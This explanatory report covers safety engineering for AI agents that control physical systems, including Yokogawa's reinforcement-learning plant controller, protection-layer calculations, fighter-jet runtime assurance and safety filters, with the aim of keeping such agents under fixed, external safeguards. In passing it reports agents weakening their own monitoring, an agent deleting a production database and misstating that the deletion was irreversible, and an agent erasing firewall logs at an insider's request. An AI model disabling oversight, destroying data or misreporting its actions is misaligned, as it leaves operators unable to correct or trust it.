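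Consensus among agents is vulnerable to what functional-safety engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose each of two agents wrongly approves one dangerous command in a hundred. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve about one in 10,000. If a tenth of each agent's mistakes have a cause that affects both, the figure rises to about eleven in 10,000. For two copies of one model reading the same faulty sensor, it could approach one in a hundred. Different models with different sensors would do better, but nobody has a dependable way to measure how independent they are. ASD's ACSC itself warns that one compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

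American agencies have since taken a similar view of AI that monitors other AI. Their voluntary guidance from October 2026 for developers' test environments cautions against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). However, the president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI for this job because there is so much data to examine. An AI monitor may well catch things that no person would have time to find, so it is useful in addition to a fixed limit, though a poor substitute for one.

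Human approval still suits planned actions but is too slow for the relief valve. People supervising a machine that rarely fails may also stop paying attention.

ASD's ACSC also wants agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. In an office, this usually only delays the work. At the vessel, an agent that stops while the feed valve is open leaves gas flowing in, so the default there has to be a safe state.

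The office guidance recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which suits plants at least as well as offices. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed this hazard-analysis method. Analysts use it to find dangerous interactions among people, software and equipment, including cases in which no single part has broken.

### Missing numbers and standards

CISA sets no numerical target for the safety of an AI system. The only performance figures in the plant guidance come from an example about a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and to improve equipment effectiveness by 10 per cent. It also caps network bandwidth use at 80 per cent. Under its safety and security requirements, it asks only that false alarms be "rare".

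The omission matters because a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model checks a generator every day, never misses a coming failure and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of healthy days. If the generator fails once in five years, operators will receive about 18 false alarms for every real failure. CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of true ones, but leaves them to decide what ratio is acceptable. One document that covers both dams and traffic signals could hardly set a single figure, but CISA could still have told operators to derive a target from each hazard, as IEC 61508 does.

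CISA acknowledges that international AI standards are mostly designed for IT, and that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of OT. It lists three European technical documents as a starting point, but all three are about cyber security, so an operator could follow them closely without learning how often the vessel's protection might fail.

CISA encourages operators to ask for AI outputs that document how the system reached a decision, but calls it an "open question" whether explanation tools are adequate for OT. The Replit agent wrongly claimed that its deletion was irreversible, which is one reason to share that caution.

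Some of the advice also conflicts with functional-safety practice. CISA recommends refining models continuously with new plant data, although changes after commissioning are a known cause of control-system incidents. It also suggests that software safety thresholds can shift from set points towards detecting more sophisticated anomalies as operators gain experience. An anomaly detector may flag a failing pump long before any fixed limit would, but if the detector is a learned model, it should supplement the 2.6 bar rule, not replace it.

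### Reasons that better models would remove

Language models have become much more capable since December 2025, which may ease some of CISA's doubts about their reliability, such as those about hallucination and forgetting. Forgetting matters for an agent that runs a plant for weeks. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Faster hardware may also shorten response times, though a model in a distant data centre will still depend on the network.

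Other reasons would remain even if the model made very few mistakes. A change in the production process can make its training data misleading. A more capable model still has no complete specification for engineers to verify, and its explanations may become more convincing without becoming easier to check. Operators would probably lose more of their manual skills, because they would take over less often. A better model may be harder to trick with malicious instructions hidden in its input, but an attacker who succeeds controls a more competent agent.

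A capable model might recognise a slow leak or a dangerous combination of readings that no fixed rule covers, so leaving it out of safety decisions could lead to deaths. Engineers can use that ability by letting the model request an early shutdown but not block or delay one that a fixed rule requires. Its mistakes then cause unnecessary shutdowns, which are expensive and sometimes hazardous, but they do not disable the relief valve.

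### Safeguards the agent cannot change

As AI agents become more capable, the case for keeping safeguards where agents cannot alter them grows stronger. In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen found that AI agents could reach and move industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory, where they paused for human approval before any physical action (Pogorelec, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them during routine work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

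ASD's ACSC gives the most concrete advice on this point. It says agents should have no write access to logs, no ability to change their own privileges, and no way to override their constraints. A person should review any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it. In the guidance's example, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

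The same principle applies to the vessel's relief threshold, alarm settings, command log and list of actions that need approval. A separate gateway should record each command so that the log doesn't depend on the agent's account. The relief function should be on equipment that the agent's network cannot reach. Some safety controllers also have a physical key switch that someone must turn before anyone can change the program, so software alone cannot change the threshold.

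A safeguard can become less effective if the agent triggers it too often, even if the agent cannot alter it. IEC's example vessel needs a risk reduction of 150, so its relief function may fail on one demand in 150. If the pressure reaches 2.6 bar once in ten years, one unprotected event is expected in about 1,500 years. If an agent seeking higher output pushes the pressure to that limit every month, the same valve allows one in about twelve and a half years. At that frequency the function also moves onto the standard's hourly scale, so its original rating no longer applies. Operators therefore need to count how often the agent triggers the protection and reduce the agent's authority if the count exceeds what the designers assumed.

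## A chemical plant controlled by reinforcement learning

In January 2022, a learned agent began controlling two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, and later became a routine part of the plant. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, built the agent, and the plant kept its existing interlocks and other safety equipment around it. The agent is part of normal control, so it has no SIL and doesn't need one as long as the equipment around it can deal with its mistakes. Process engineers have a standard way to calculate how good that equipment must be.

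### Two valves on a butadiene column

The distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Heat at the bottom boils the mixture, and the more volatile substances rise as vapour while the rest stays liquid. Butadiene and the substances mixed with it boil at similar temperatures, so the column needs steady conditions. A swing in the liquid level can spoil the product, and too much steam wastes energy. Another aim was to use as much waste heat as possible, while rain and snow kept changing the temperature around the column.

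Ordinary automation could not handle this. Most control loops use PID control, which calculates a correction from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust the set points of those loops. Yokogawa (2022) explains that PID control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and that advanced control responds poorly to events such as rapid vaporisation. Operators at Yokkaichi therefore set both valves by hand.

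The agent took over this manual job. It sends positions directly to the valves, which gives it more authority than an agent that writes a set point for a conventional controller to follow. But it controls only two valves, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could use any access key it found.

### Training and checking

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring a higher total. Nobody would let it practise on a live column, so Yokogawa trained the agent on a simulated one, built from design information for the real plant. JSR, the chemical company that then owned the plant, supplied the details. (Its rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022.)

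Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It adjusts its policy, the rule that links sensor readings to valve movements, in small steps and treats each valve's movement as a separate factor. Eight valves with ten possible movements each have 100 million combinations but only 80 individual movements, so this greatly reduces what the program has to learn. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, quoted by Yokogawa (2023), calls the design of the reward function the key to the method. A reward that counts product quality and steam but not the distance to a trip limit does not discourage the agent from approaching that limit.

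The companies then checked the model in stages. They ran it on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next they ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Operators also typed its chosen valve positions into the control system, which amounts to human approval of every action. The companies connected the model to the valves only after these checks, and human supervision then replaced approval of each action.

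Past data are a limited test of the agent because they show only what followed the operator's choices. If the agent would have opened a valve further than the operator did, the effect has to be simulated. The stage in which the agent's values were typed in by hand therefore gave the first real evidence of how the column responded to the agent.

### What stayed outside the agent

The trial of direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and operators only had to monitor. The existing interlocks and other safety functions stayed in force, and the companies planned in advance how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. The agent worked through CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's control system, which has its own interlocks and operates alongside separate emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment.

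Plant staff could also switch the agent off. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study based on interviews with them, staff say they had no worries because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. The case study also reports that during the 35 days, operators rang a member of staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Asking first may use up the time in which stopping the agent would help, so a plant should make it clear beforehand that anyone on shift may stop it without permission.

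Falling back to "normal operation" was also demanding, because PID and advanced control had already failed on these two valves and experienced people had to control them manually. Yokogawa lists relief from that work as a benefit of the agent, and the plant's managers mention the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for wanting it. Both are good reasons to automate, but they also mean fewer people will be able to take over the column at short notice.

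### Results, and two later installations

The column's products met their specifications throughout the 35 days. The agent resumed control after a maintenance shutdown, and by March 2023, when ENEOS Materials formally adopted it, it had run for almost a year while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa reports that holding the column's liquid level took 40 per cent less steam than under manual control, which is not a measure of savings across the whole plant. Staff say the agent keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and they would like to reach 2 per cent.

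Nearly all of these results come from the companies that built, bought and promoted the system. They are plausible, because a steadier level should need less steam and the company running the plant would have had little reason to keep a troublesome agent. The most useful safety figures would be how often the agent set off an alarm, tripped an interlock or had to be stopped, but the companies report none of these. One employee says the agent is 100 per cent reliable but does not define reliability.

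In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its agents were running together at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. They control the unit that uses a liquid called amine to remove acid gases, such as poisonous hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), which carries the companies' statement, describes the same steps as at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied. It introduced them in three phases. In the first results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and electricity use by about 5 per cent, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

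The agent is now becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa's Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of CENTUM with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary published without human review, the agent now runs as a block inside the field control station, the controller that also runs the ordinary loops. According to the same summary, more than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been installed since 1975. Many more plants could therefore soon have to decide how much protection such an agent needs.

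### The layers of a process plant

The pressure vessel in the earlier examples relied on one protection. Process plants usually have several, which act in turn as a situation gets worse. On an imaginary column that normally runs at 4 bar, they might work like this:

1. Normal control holds the pressure near 4 bar by adjusting the steam. The agent works in this layer.
2. At 4.5 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator cuts the steam by hand.
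3. At 5 bar the safety instrumented system shuts off the steam, using its own sensor, logic and valve.
4. At 5.5 bar the pressure pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, and the vapour goes to a flare, which burns it.

Yokogawa sells separate equipment for these layers. In a Japanese brochure for CENTUM VP, it describes a safety control station as the last bastion of safety and lists it separately from the station that runs normal control. The safety control station is certified for functions up to SIL 3.

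### Why normal control gets little credit

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants. It lets designers credit a protection in the normal control system with reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most (a probability of failure on demand of 0.1). To claim a larger reduction, they must build the protection to the same standard as a safety instrumented system. They also may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in eleven years (0.00001 times an hour).

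The standard is this cautious because plants often change their control systems. Engineers retune loops, operators switch controllers to manual, and few of these changes go through the checks that a safety function requires. Accidents also commonly start with a failure in normal control, and a controller that has just caused an overpressure can hardly be relied on to correct it.

Because of this caution, the safety calculation doesn't depend on excellent normal control, so a plant can replace a PID loop or a human operator with a neural network or an FKDPP model without certifying the replacement as a safety function. However, the rules only limit how reliable designers may assume the control system to be, not how unreliable it may actually be. An agent that causes trouble once a month is much worse than the limit of once in eleven years, and the other layers would have to compensate.

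Alarms get limited credit too. An alarm usually passes through the normal control system, so the factor-of-ten limit applies however good the operator is. To earn even that credit, an alarm needs a sensor that did not cause the problem, a clear message, an action the operator has practised, and enough time to respond (analysts commonly want at least ten minutes). The four-minute warning in the earlier vessel example would probably earn no credit. The PFD of 0.1 has to cover a broken sensor and an operator busy with another alarm, as well as ordinary mistakes.

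At a column like Yokkaichi's, operators would respond by taking control of the valves back from the agent. A plant that wants to keep claiming 0.1 should therefore have operators practise this on a simulator, and the one used to train the agent would be adequate.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

Engineers combine the layers in a layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often something starts the event and multiply by the probability that each layer fails to stop it:

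accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × ...

For the imaginary column, assume the agent lets the pressure rise too far 0.5 times a year, or once every two years. The alarm response has a PFD of 0.1 and the relief valve a PFD of 0.01. The owner will accept one rupture in 100,000 years from this cause, or 0.00001 a year. Without the safety instrumented system, the frequency would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, or one rupture in 2,000 years. The safety instrumented system must reduce this frequency by a factor of 50, so its PFD may be at most 0.00001 / 0.0005 = 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band.

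If the agent also managed the alarms, it could pick out the important ones when a disturbance sets off dozens at once. But the fault that makes the agent overheat the column may also make it suppress the alarm, so the alarm would no longer count as an independent layer, and its PFD in the calculation would become 1. The safety instrumented system would then need a PFD of at most 0.002, which is SIL 2.

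| Case | Overpressures a year | Alarm PFD | Relief valve PFD | Highest PFD allowed for the safety instrumented system | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the valves only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | SIL 1 |
| Agent also manages the alarms | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| Agent controls the valves only but errs ten times as often | 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| Control system at the best rate IEC 61511 lets designers assume | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | Below SIL 1 |

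Any proposal to let the agent manage alarms should include the cost of moving the shutdown system from SIL 1 to SIL 2. A hidden fault in a shutdown system lasts, on average, half the time between tests. If such a fault appears once in 25 years and technicians test the system every year, the PFD is about 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. To reach 0.002 by testing alone, they would have to test about every five weeks, so the owner would more likely buy a second sensor and valve.

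Giving the alarm no credit is a pessimistic convention, since an agent that overheats the column would sometimes still raise the alarm. The plant's operators could try to measure how often, but they would need a record of the agent's failures, which they are trying to prevent.

The calculation assumes that each layer can prevent the rupture alone and fails independently of the agent and of the other layers. It also assumes, pessimistically, that every overpressure that gets past all the layers bursts the column. The target covers only this one cause, so a loss of cooling water or a fire needs its own calculation, and the owner has to add up the results. Demands on the safety instrumented system must also stay below about one a year, or its failures have to be measured per hour. An agent that made five errors a year and also managed the alarms would exceed that limit.

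### How often the agent errs

Of the numbers in the calculation, the 0.5 depends most on the agent, and it is hard to support with evidence. If errors occur at random at a steady rate, T years without one give 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/T a year. Even if the 35-day trial had no errors, it is therefore compatible with up to 31 a year. A year without errors lowers the limit to three. It takes six such years to support 0.5, and about 34 to support the lowest rate that IEC 61511 lets designers assume.

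Simulation can provide thousands of extra years of operation, but only for the disturbances its designers modelled. Pooling records from many plants helps less than it seems to, because each column has its own trained model and local weather.

The agent should be compared with the operators it replaced, who also made mistakes, and a steadier column may well need its protections less often. But the safety benefit depends on how the plant uses the extra steadiness. According to Yokogawa's 2022 release, smaller deviations under advanced process control let a plant run closer to its limits, and the same would be true with an agent. If a column must keep its level below 80 per cent, a controller that lets the level swing by 5 points can aim for 75, and one that lets it swing by 2 can aim for 78. The higher target lets the column make more product or use less steam, but leaves less room for a disturbance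 that neither controller has met before. If the plant moves the target, it has given up the safety benefit for production, and the old estimate of 0.5 no longer applies.

### Shared sensors and other common causes

A common-cause failure can disable several layers of protection at once and make the true risk far higher than the calculated risk. Agents that check one another have the same problem.

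The simplest case is a shared sensor. Suppose one pressure sensor serves the agent, the alarm and the safety instrumented system, and it sticks at a normal reading once in 50 years. The agent may then keep adding steam while neither the alarm nor the shutdown triggers, which leaves only the relief valve to prevent a rupture. If every stuck reading leads to an overpressure, the frequency of rupture from this fault alone is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year, which is 20 times the owner's target. Raising the rest of the safety instrumented system to SIL 3 would not change that frequency.

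The two protections can also share something less visible than a sensor. Butadiene can form a hard polymer, which might block both the inlet of the relief valve and the small pipe that leads to a pressure sensor. One maintenance team might set both protections wrongly on the same day. If both protections failed together in such ways on one demand in 1,000, the risk in the first case would rise from 1 to about 6 ruptures in 100,000 years.

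An agent can add further shared points of failure. If it runs inside the field control station, as Le Fil IA describes, one fault in that controller could affect both the agent and any alarms or interlocks the controller also runs. When a failure in the normal control system causes the event, IEC 61511 allows credit for at most one protective layer within that system, and only if the layer is separate from the part that failed. Yokogawa also advertises a single operator display for alarms from both normal control and the safety system. The shared display is convenient, and the automatic shutdown doesn't depend on it, but if the display fails, the operator loses both sets of alarms.

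The new CENTUM also has a function that estimates a product's composition from temperatures, pressures and flows. Operators can use the estimate instead of waiting for a laboratory result. It can't serve as an independent check on the instruments it is calculated from, because if their readings are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

### Hazards nobody listed

A layer-of-protection analysis covers only the events that someone thought of. Engineers usually identify these events by going through a plant section by section and asking what would happen if a flow were too high or a valve failed shut. They tend to leave out combinations of two unlikely faults because they expect the two to coincide rarely.

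An agent can undermine this reasoning. Yokkaichi's staff say that the agent can operate both valves at once, which a person can't, and that it sometimes moves them in ways no human would think of. The staff value this and have learned from it. But the agent may deliberately and frequently choose a combination that occurred only by rare coincidence under manual control. Before an agent is put into service, the hazard study should therefore consider every combination of positions it can command. This is practical for two valves but much harder for a group of agents like the one at Fadhili. A fixed limit on how far or how fast the valves can move together would also help, provided it is outside the model.

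A layer can also work as designed without preventing an accident. In 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation column. The relief valves opened and the column did not burst, but flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people. In a calculation that covered only rupture, those relief valves would have counted as a success.

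### New versions of the model

Yokogawa's two accounts of the first year differ on whether the model changed. The 2023 release cites as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The case study describes a new, more stable version that was put into use after a scheduled shutdown in April 2022. The accounts may refer to different times, but they leave it unclear which version produced the year's good results.

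The version matters because a record of safe operation is evidence about the model that produced it. When a plant installs a new model, the count of years without an incident starts again, unless engineers can show that the new model behaves like the old one wherever it matters. Yokkaichi's staff were building another version at the time of the interviews and said they could return to the current one if the new one didn't work. Being able to switch back is a good safeguard against a model that performs poorly in its first weeks, but a dangerous response to a rare disturbance might not appear for years.

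Plants can reduce this problem by installing more protection than the current model seems to need. With a safety instrumented system at a PFD of 0.002 and independent alarms, the hypothetical column meets its target even if the agent makes five errors a year. About seven months without an error would support a claim that the rate is no higher than that, compared with six years for a rate of 0.5 a year. The owner could therefore replace the model every year or two and still have adequate evidence for each version.

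## Fighter jets: automatic ground-collision avoidance and the machine-learning X-62A

A process-plant interlock can use a fixed pressure limit, but a fighter jet has no equivalent fixed altitude limit, because an altitude that is safe in level flight may be too low for pulling out of a steep dive. A jet's protection system must therefore continually calculate whether the aircraft can still recover, which is the monitor's function in runtime assurance. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried such a monitor to keep human pilots from flying into the ground. In 2023, an experimental F-16, the X-62A, relied on an older monitor while machine-learned agents flew it in mock dogfights.

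### Pulling up at the last moment

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. Hard turns can make them black out, and a pilot who is disoriented or focused on a target may not notice the terrain. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's page on its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Engineers had studied automatic recovery since the 1980s, but Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the serious effort to build an operational system to 2007, when the Pentagon wanted to prevent the leading causes of accidents.

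Auto GCAS works in a repeating cycle:

1. It reads the jet's position and velocity and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital map stored on board.
2. It predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
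4. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the flight controls carry out the recovery.
5. As soon as the jet is going to clear the ground, the pilot has control again.

The system compares the terrain with the path the jet would follow in a recovery, not with its present path. If a pilot dives straight at a mountainside, the system does nothing as long as a pull-up begun at that moment would still clear it. Pilots can also override the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, reports that pilots accepted the recovery manoeuvre partly because it matched their own training.

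A student training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the jet headed for the ground. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system began rolling it upright, then the student came round and pulled up harder. Requiring human approval would not have worked here, because the only person who could have given it was unconscious.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

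The designers ranked their requirements. An online introduction from the FAA VAIL Project gives the order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the pilot's situation worse.
2. Do not interfere. The system must stay out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing ground collisions comes last, even though it is the system's whole purpose, because a sudden 5g pull is itself dangerous, for example if the position reading is wrong and another jet is flying just above. An unnecessary pull-up might kill someone, whereas a relief valve that opens unnecessarily mostly wastes gas. When the system detects signs that its data may be wrong, it therefore does nothing, even though it will occasionally fail to prevent a crash as a result.

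The second requirement exists because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting normal flying, and because an unnecessary pull-up can distract or disorient them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The Therac-25's operators saw dozens of harmless malfunctions a day and got used to them. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS avoids most nuisances by acting only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up. Waiting that long leaves little room for error in the prediction.

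### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Tal Galaor, the head of its Israeli branch, said in December 2026 that it had saved at least that many, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system too (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Parts of the company's page still refer to 2019 as a future year, so the count may be several years old.

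Counting a save also means judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but a pilot who was awake might have pulled up a moment later. The maker doesn't report how many pull-ups were unnecessary or how many jets fitted with the system crashed anyway.

Even a perfect record of 12 successes in 12 emergencies would be weak statistical evidence. It would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the probability of failure on demand is below about 22 per cent, which is not low enough for SIL 1. Confidence in the system has to come mainly from analysis and testing of its design, which outsiders can't easily repeat. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) proposes its own design and states that its authors know of no unclassified study with a complete framework.

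### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the general pattern, which he called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system in normal operation. A monitor checks the system's state, and if it detects a safety risk, a switch transfers control to a simple, verified backup. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls had a secondary controller based on the 747's older, simpler control laws.

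| Part | Auto GCAS | X-62A in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | Human pilot | Machine-learned agent |
| Monitor | Comparison of the recovery path with the terrain | Checks on more than 200 limits |
| Backup | Roll to wings level and 5g pull | Automatic stabilisation, then a safety pilot |
| Switch | Takes control, then returns it to the pilot | Disconnects the agent |

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but the same pattern can be used with any unverified controller. Engineers need strong evidence only for the monitor, the backup and the switch, and they can replace the controller without repeating that work. ASTM International, a standards body, made the pattern a recommended practice for aircraft, F3269. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify neural-network controllers, until engineers can prove enough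 about the networks themselves.

### The recoverable region

The monitor needs a way to determine when it is too late to switch to the backup. No manoeuvre can save a jet in a vertical dive at 1,000 feet, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can still reach safety without breaking a limit on the way.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a recoverable state precisely. Let x be the aircraft's state (altitude, angles, speed and so on) and let φ(t, x) be the state after t seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The state x is recoverable if φ(t, x) stays within every limit from t = 0 to some time T, and φ(T, x) lies in a smaller set of states where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. A computer can check this in flight by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state,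 which is roughly what Auto GCAS does.

The region depends on how well the backup performs. On the night of 8 December 2020, an F-16 pilot from Wisconsin became disoriented over a forest in Michigan and died in the crash. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), the jet was descending at 45 degrees and 550 knots when it was 7,500 feet above sea level. An immediate wings-level pull at 7g would have recovered it within about 2,000 feet. At 4g, the most the pilot is thought to have pulled, recovery would have taken 3,500 to 4,000 feet. A monitor designed for a 7g recovery would therefore have switched at least 1,500 feet too late if the backup pulled only 4g.

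The switch must happen inside the region, with a margin, because the unverified controller could issue the worst possible commands between one check and the next. At the speed and angle of the Michigan dive, a jet loses about 650 feet a second. If the monitor and the control surfaces together take half a second to respond, the switch has to come about 330 feet early.

### The X-62A's safety trips

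The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California has used for more than 20 years to test flight controls. In December 2022 it became the first fighter with machine-learning agents in control of its flight path, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agents had learned dogfighting from billions of simulated engagements. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team had to add one before live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told Space Daily that the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations.

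The agents operated within a system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits, and when the jet approaches one of them, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, who flew as a safety pilot in the programme, found the handover disconcerting because the situation keeps looking bad for a moment before it improves. But he trusted the trips enough that the school rated every flight "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

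The dogfights against a human-flown F-16 took place in September 2023. The U.S. Air Force reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second. Limits on the X-62A's own state can't by themselves keep it away from another aircraft, so the gradual build-up and the safety pilots mattered too. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) is a hazard analysis for a different flight test, in which a neural network was to fly as wingman. The plan included runtime assurance against collisions and enough extra space for a safety pilot in either aircraft to recover.

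### How often the protections acted

Safety pilots in the X-62A could disconnect the agent independently of the automatic trips, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to MilitaryLeak (2024). Hefron said the same of the flights leading up to them. No public count of the automatic trips seems to exist. That count would be more informative about the agents than the number of human interventions, because it would show how often the agents approached a limit. The outcome of the first dogfights is classified.

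According to DefenseScoop (2024), the Defense Department counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while *First AI Dogfights* reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights began. Either way, the sample is small. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 without a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as one flight in eight.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Engineers loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after takeoff. At a chemical plant, each new version of a model would restart the count of years without an incident. The Test Pilot School could accept these changes because it did not change the safety trips. The trips' quarter-century of use remained relevant whichever agent was flying, though an agent might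 reach combinations of speed and attitude that earlier experiments had not.

### From one test aircraft to ordinary F-16s

The successor programme, VENOM, converts standard F-16s so that agents can fly them. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the first check flights took place in June 2026 and that an agent took control about a month later, while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit. According to DARPA (2026), the jet's core software is unchanged and the pilot flips a switch to move between human and AI control. DARPA's announcement does not mention an equivalent of the X-62A's safety trips, though the aircraft may well have one.

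DARPA plans to test several agents in these jets, first for combat beyond visual range and eventually for missions in which human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. The X-62A's safety trips hand control to a person on board, but an uncrewed aircraft has no one on board to take over, so its automatic backup has to reach a safe state by itself.

### A safety filter for a braking vehicle

A trip ends the experiment, which is acceptable in a test but inconvenient when a vehicle has to complete a task. A safety filter instead passes on the agent's commands while they are safe and otherwise changes them as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, which combines a formula for the remaining safety margin with a limit on how fast that margin may shrink.

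Take a vehicle that is heading for a wall at distance d and speed v. Its acceleration is u, which is negative when it brakes, and its brakes can slow it by at most a. At full braking it needs v²/(2a) to stop, so its margin is

h = d − v²/(2a)

The recoverable region consists of all states in which h is zero or more. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance changes at the rate vu/a, so

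dh/dt = −v − vu/a

The filter requires that h shrink no faster than αh, where α is a constant the designer picks. That means −v − vu/a ≥ −αh, which rearranges to

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Under this rule, h can approach zero but never fall below it, because the permitted rate of loss shrinks with the margin. The vehicle can always obey the rule, because the required braking never exceeds a as long as h is not negative.

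Suppose v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, with the wall 14 m away. The stopping distance is 10 m, so h is 4 m, and the rule gives u ≤ 5 × (0.2 − 1) = −4 m/s². If the agent commands gentle braking of 1 m/s², the filter increases it to 4 m/s², but it leaves a braking command of 4.5 m/s² unchanged. The table shows the limit at other distances for the same speed.

| Distance to wall | Margin the filter calculates | Highest permitted acceleration | True margin on ice |
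|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | +2.5 m/s² | 15 m |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 | 5 m |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −5 m |
| 14 m | 4 m | −4 m/s² | −11 m |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −15 m |

A last-moment switch like Auto GCAS would do nothing until the vehicle was 10 m from the wall and then brake as hard as possible. The filter starts to require braking at 30 m. Raising α to 2 would delay that requirement to 15 m and make the braking sharper, so α sets how early the filter interferes.

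The last column is for ice, where the brakes can manage only 2 m/s² and the stopping distance is 25 m. At 14 m from the wall, the filter still calculates a margin of 4 m and correctly calculates that braking at 4 m/s² is enough. But the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², and the vehicle hits the wall at about 6.6 m/s. This happens even though the proof is correct, because the proof assumes a dry road.

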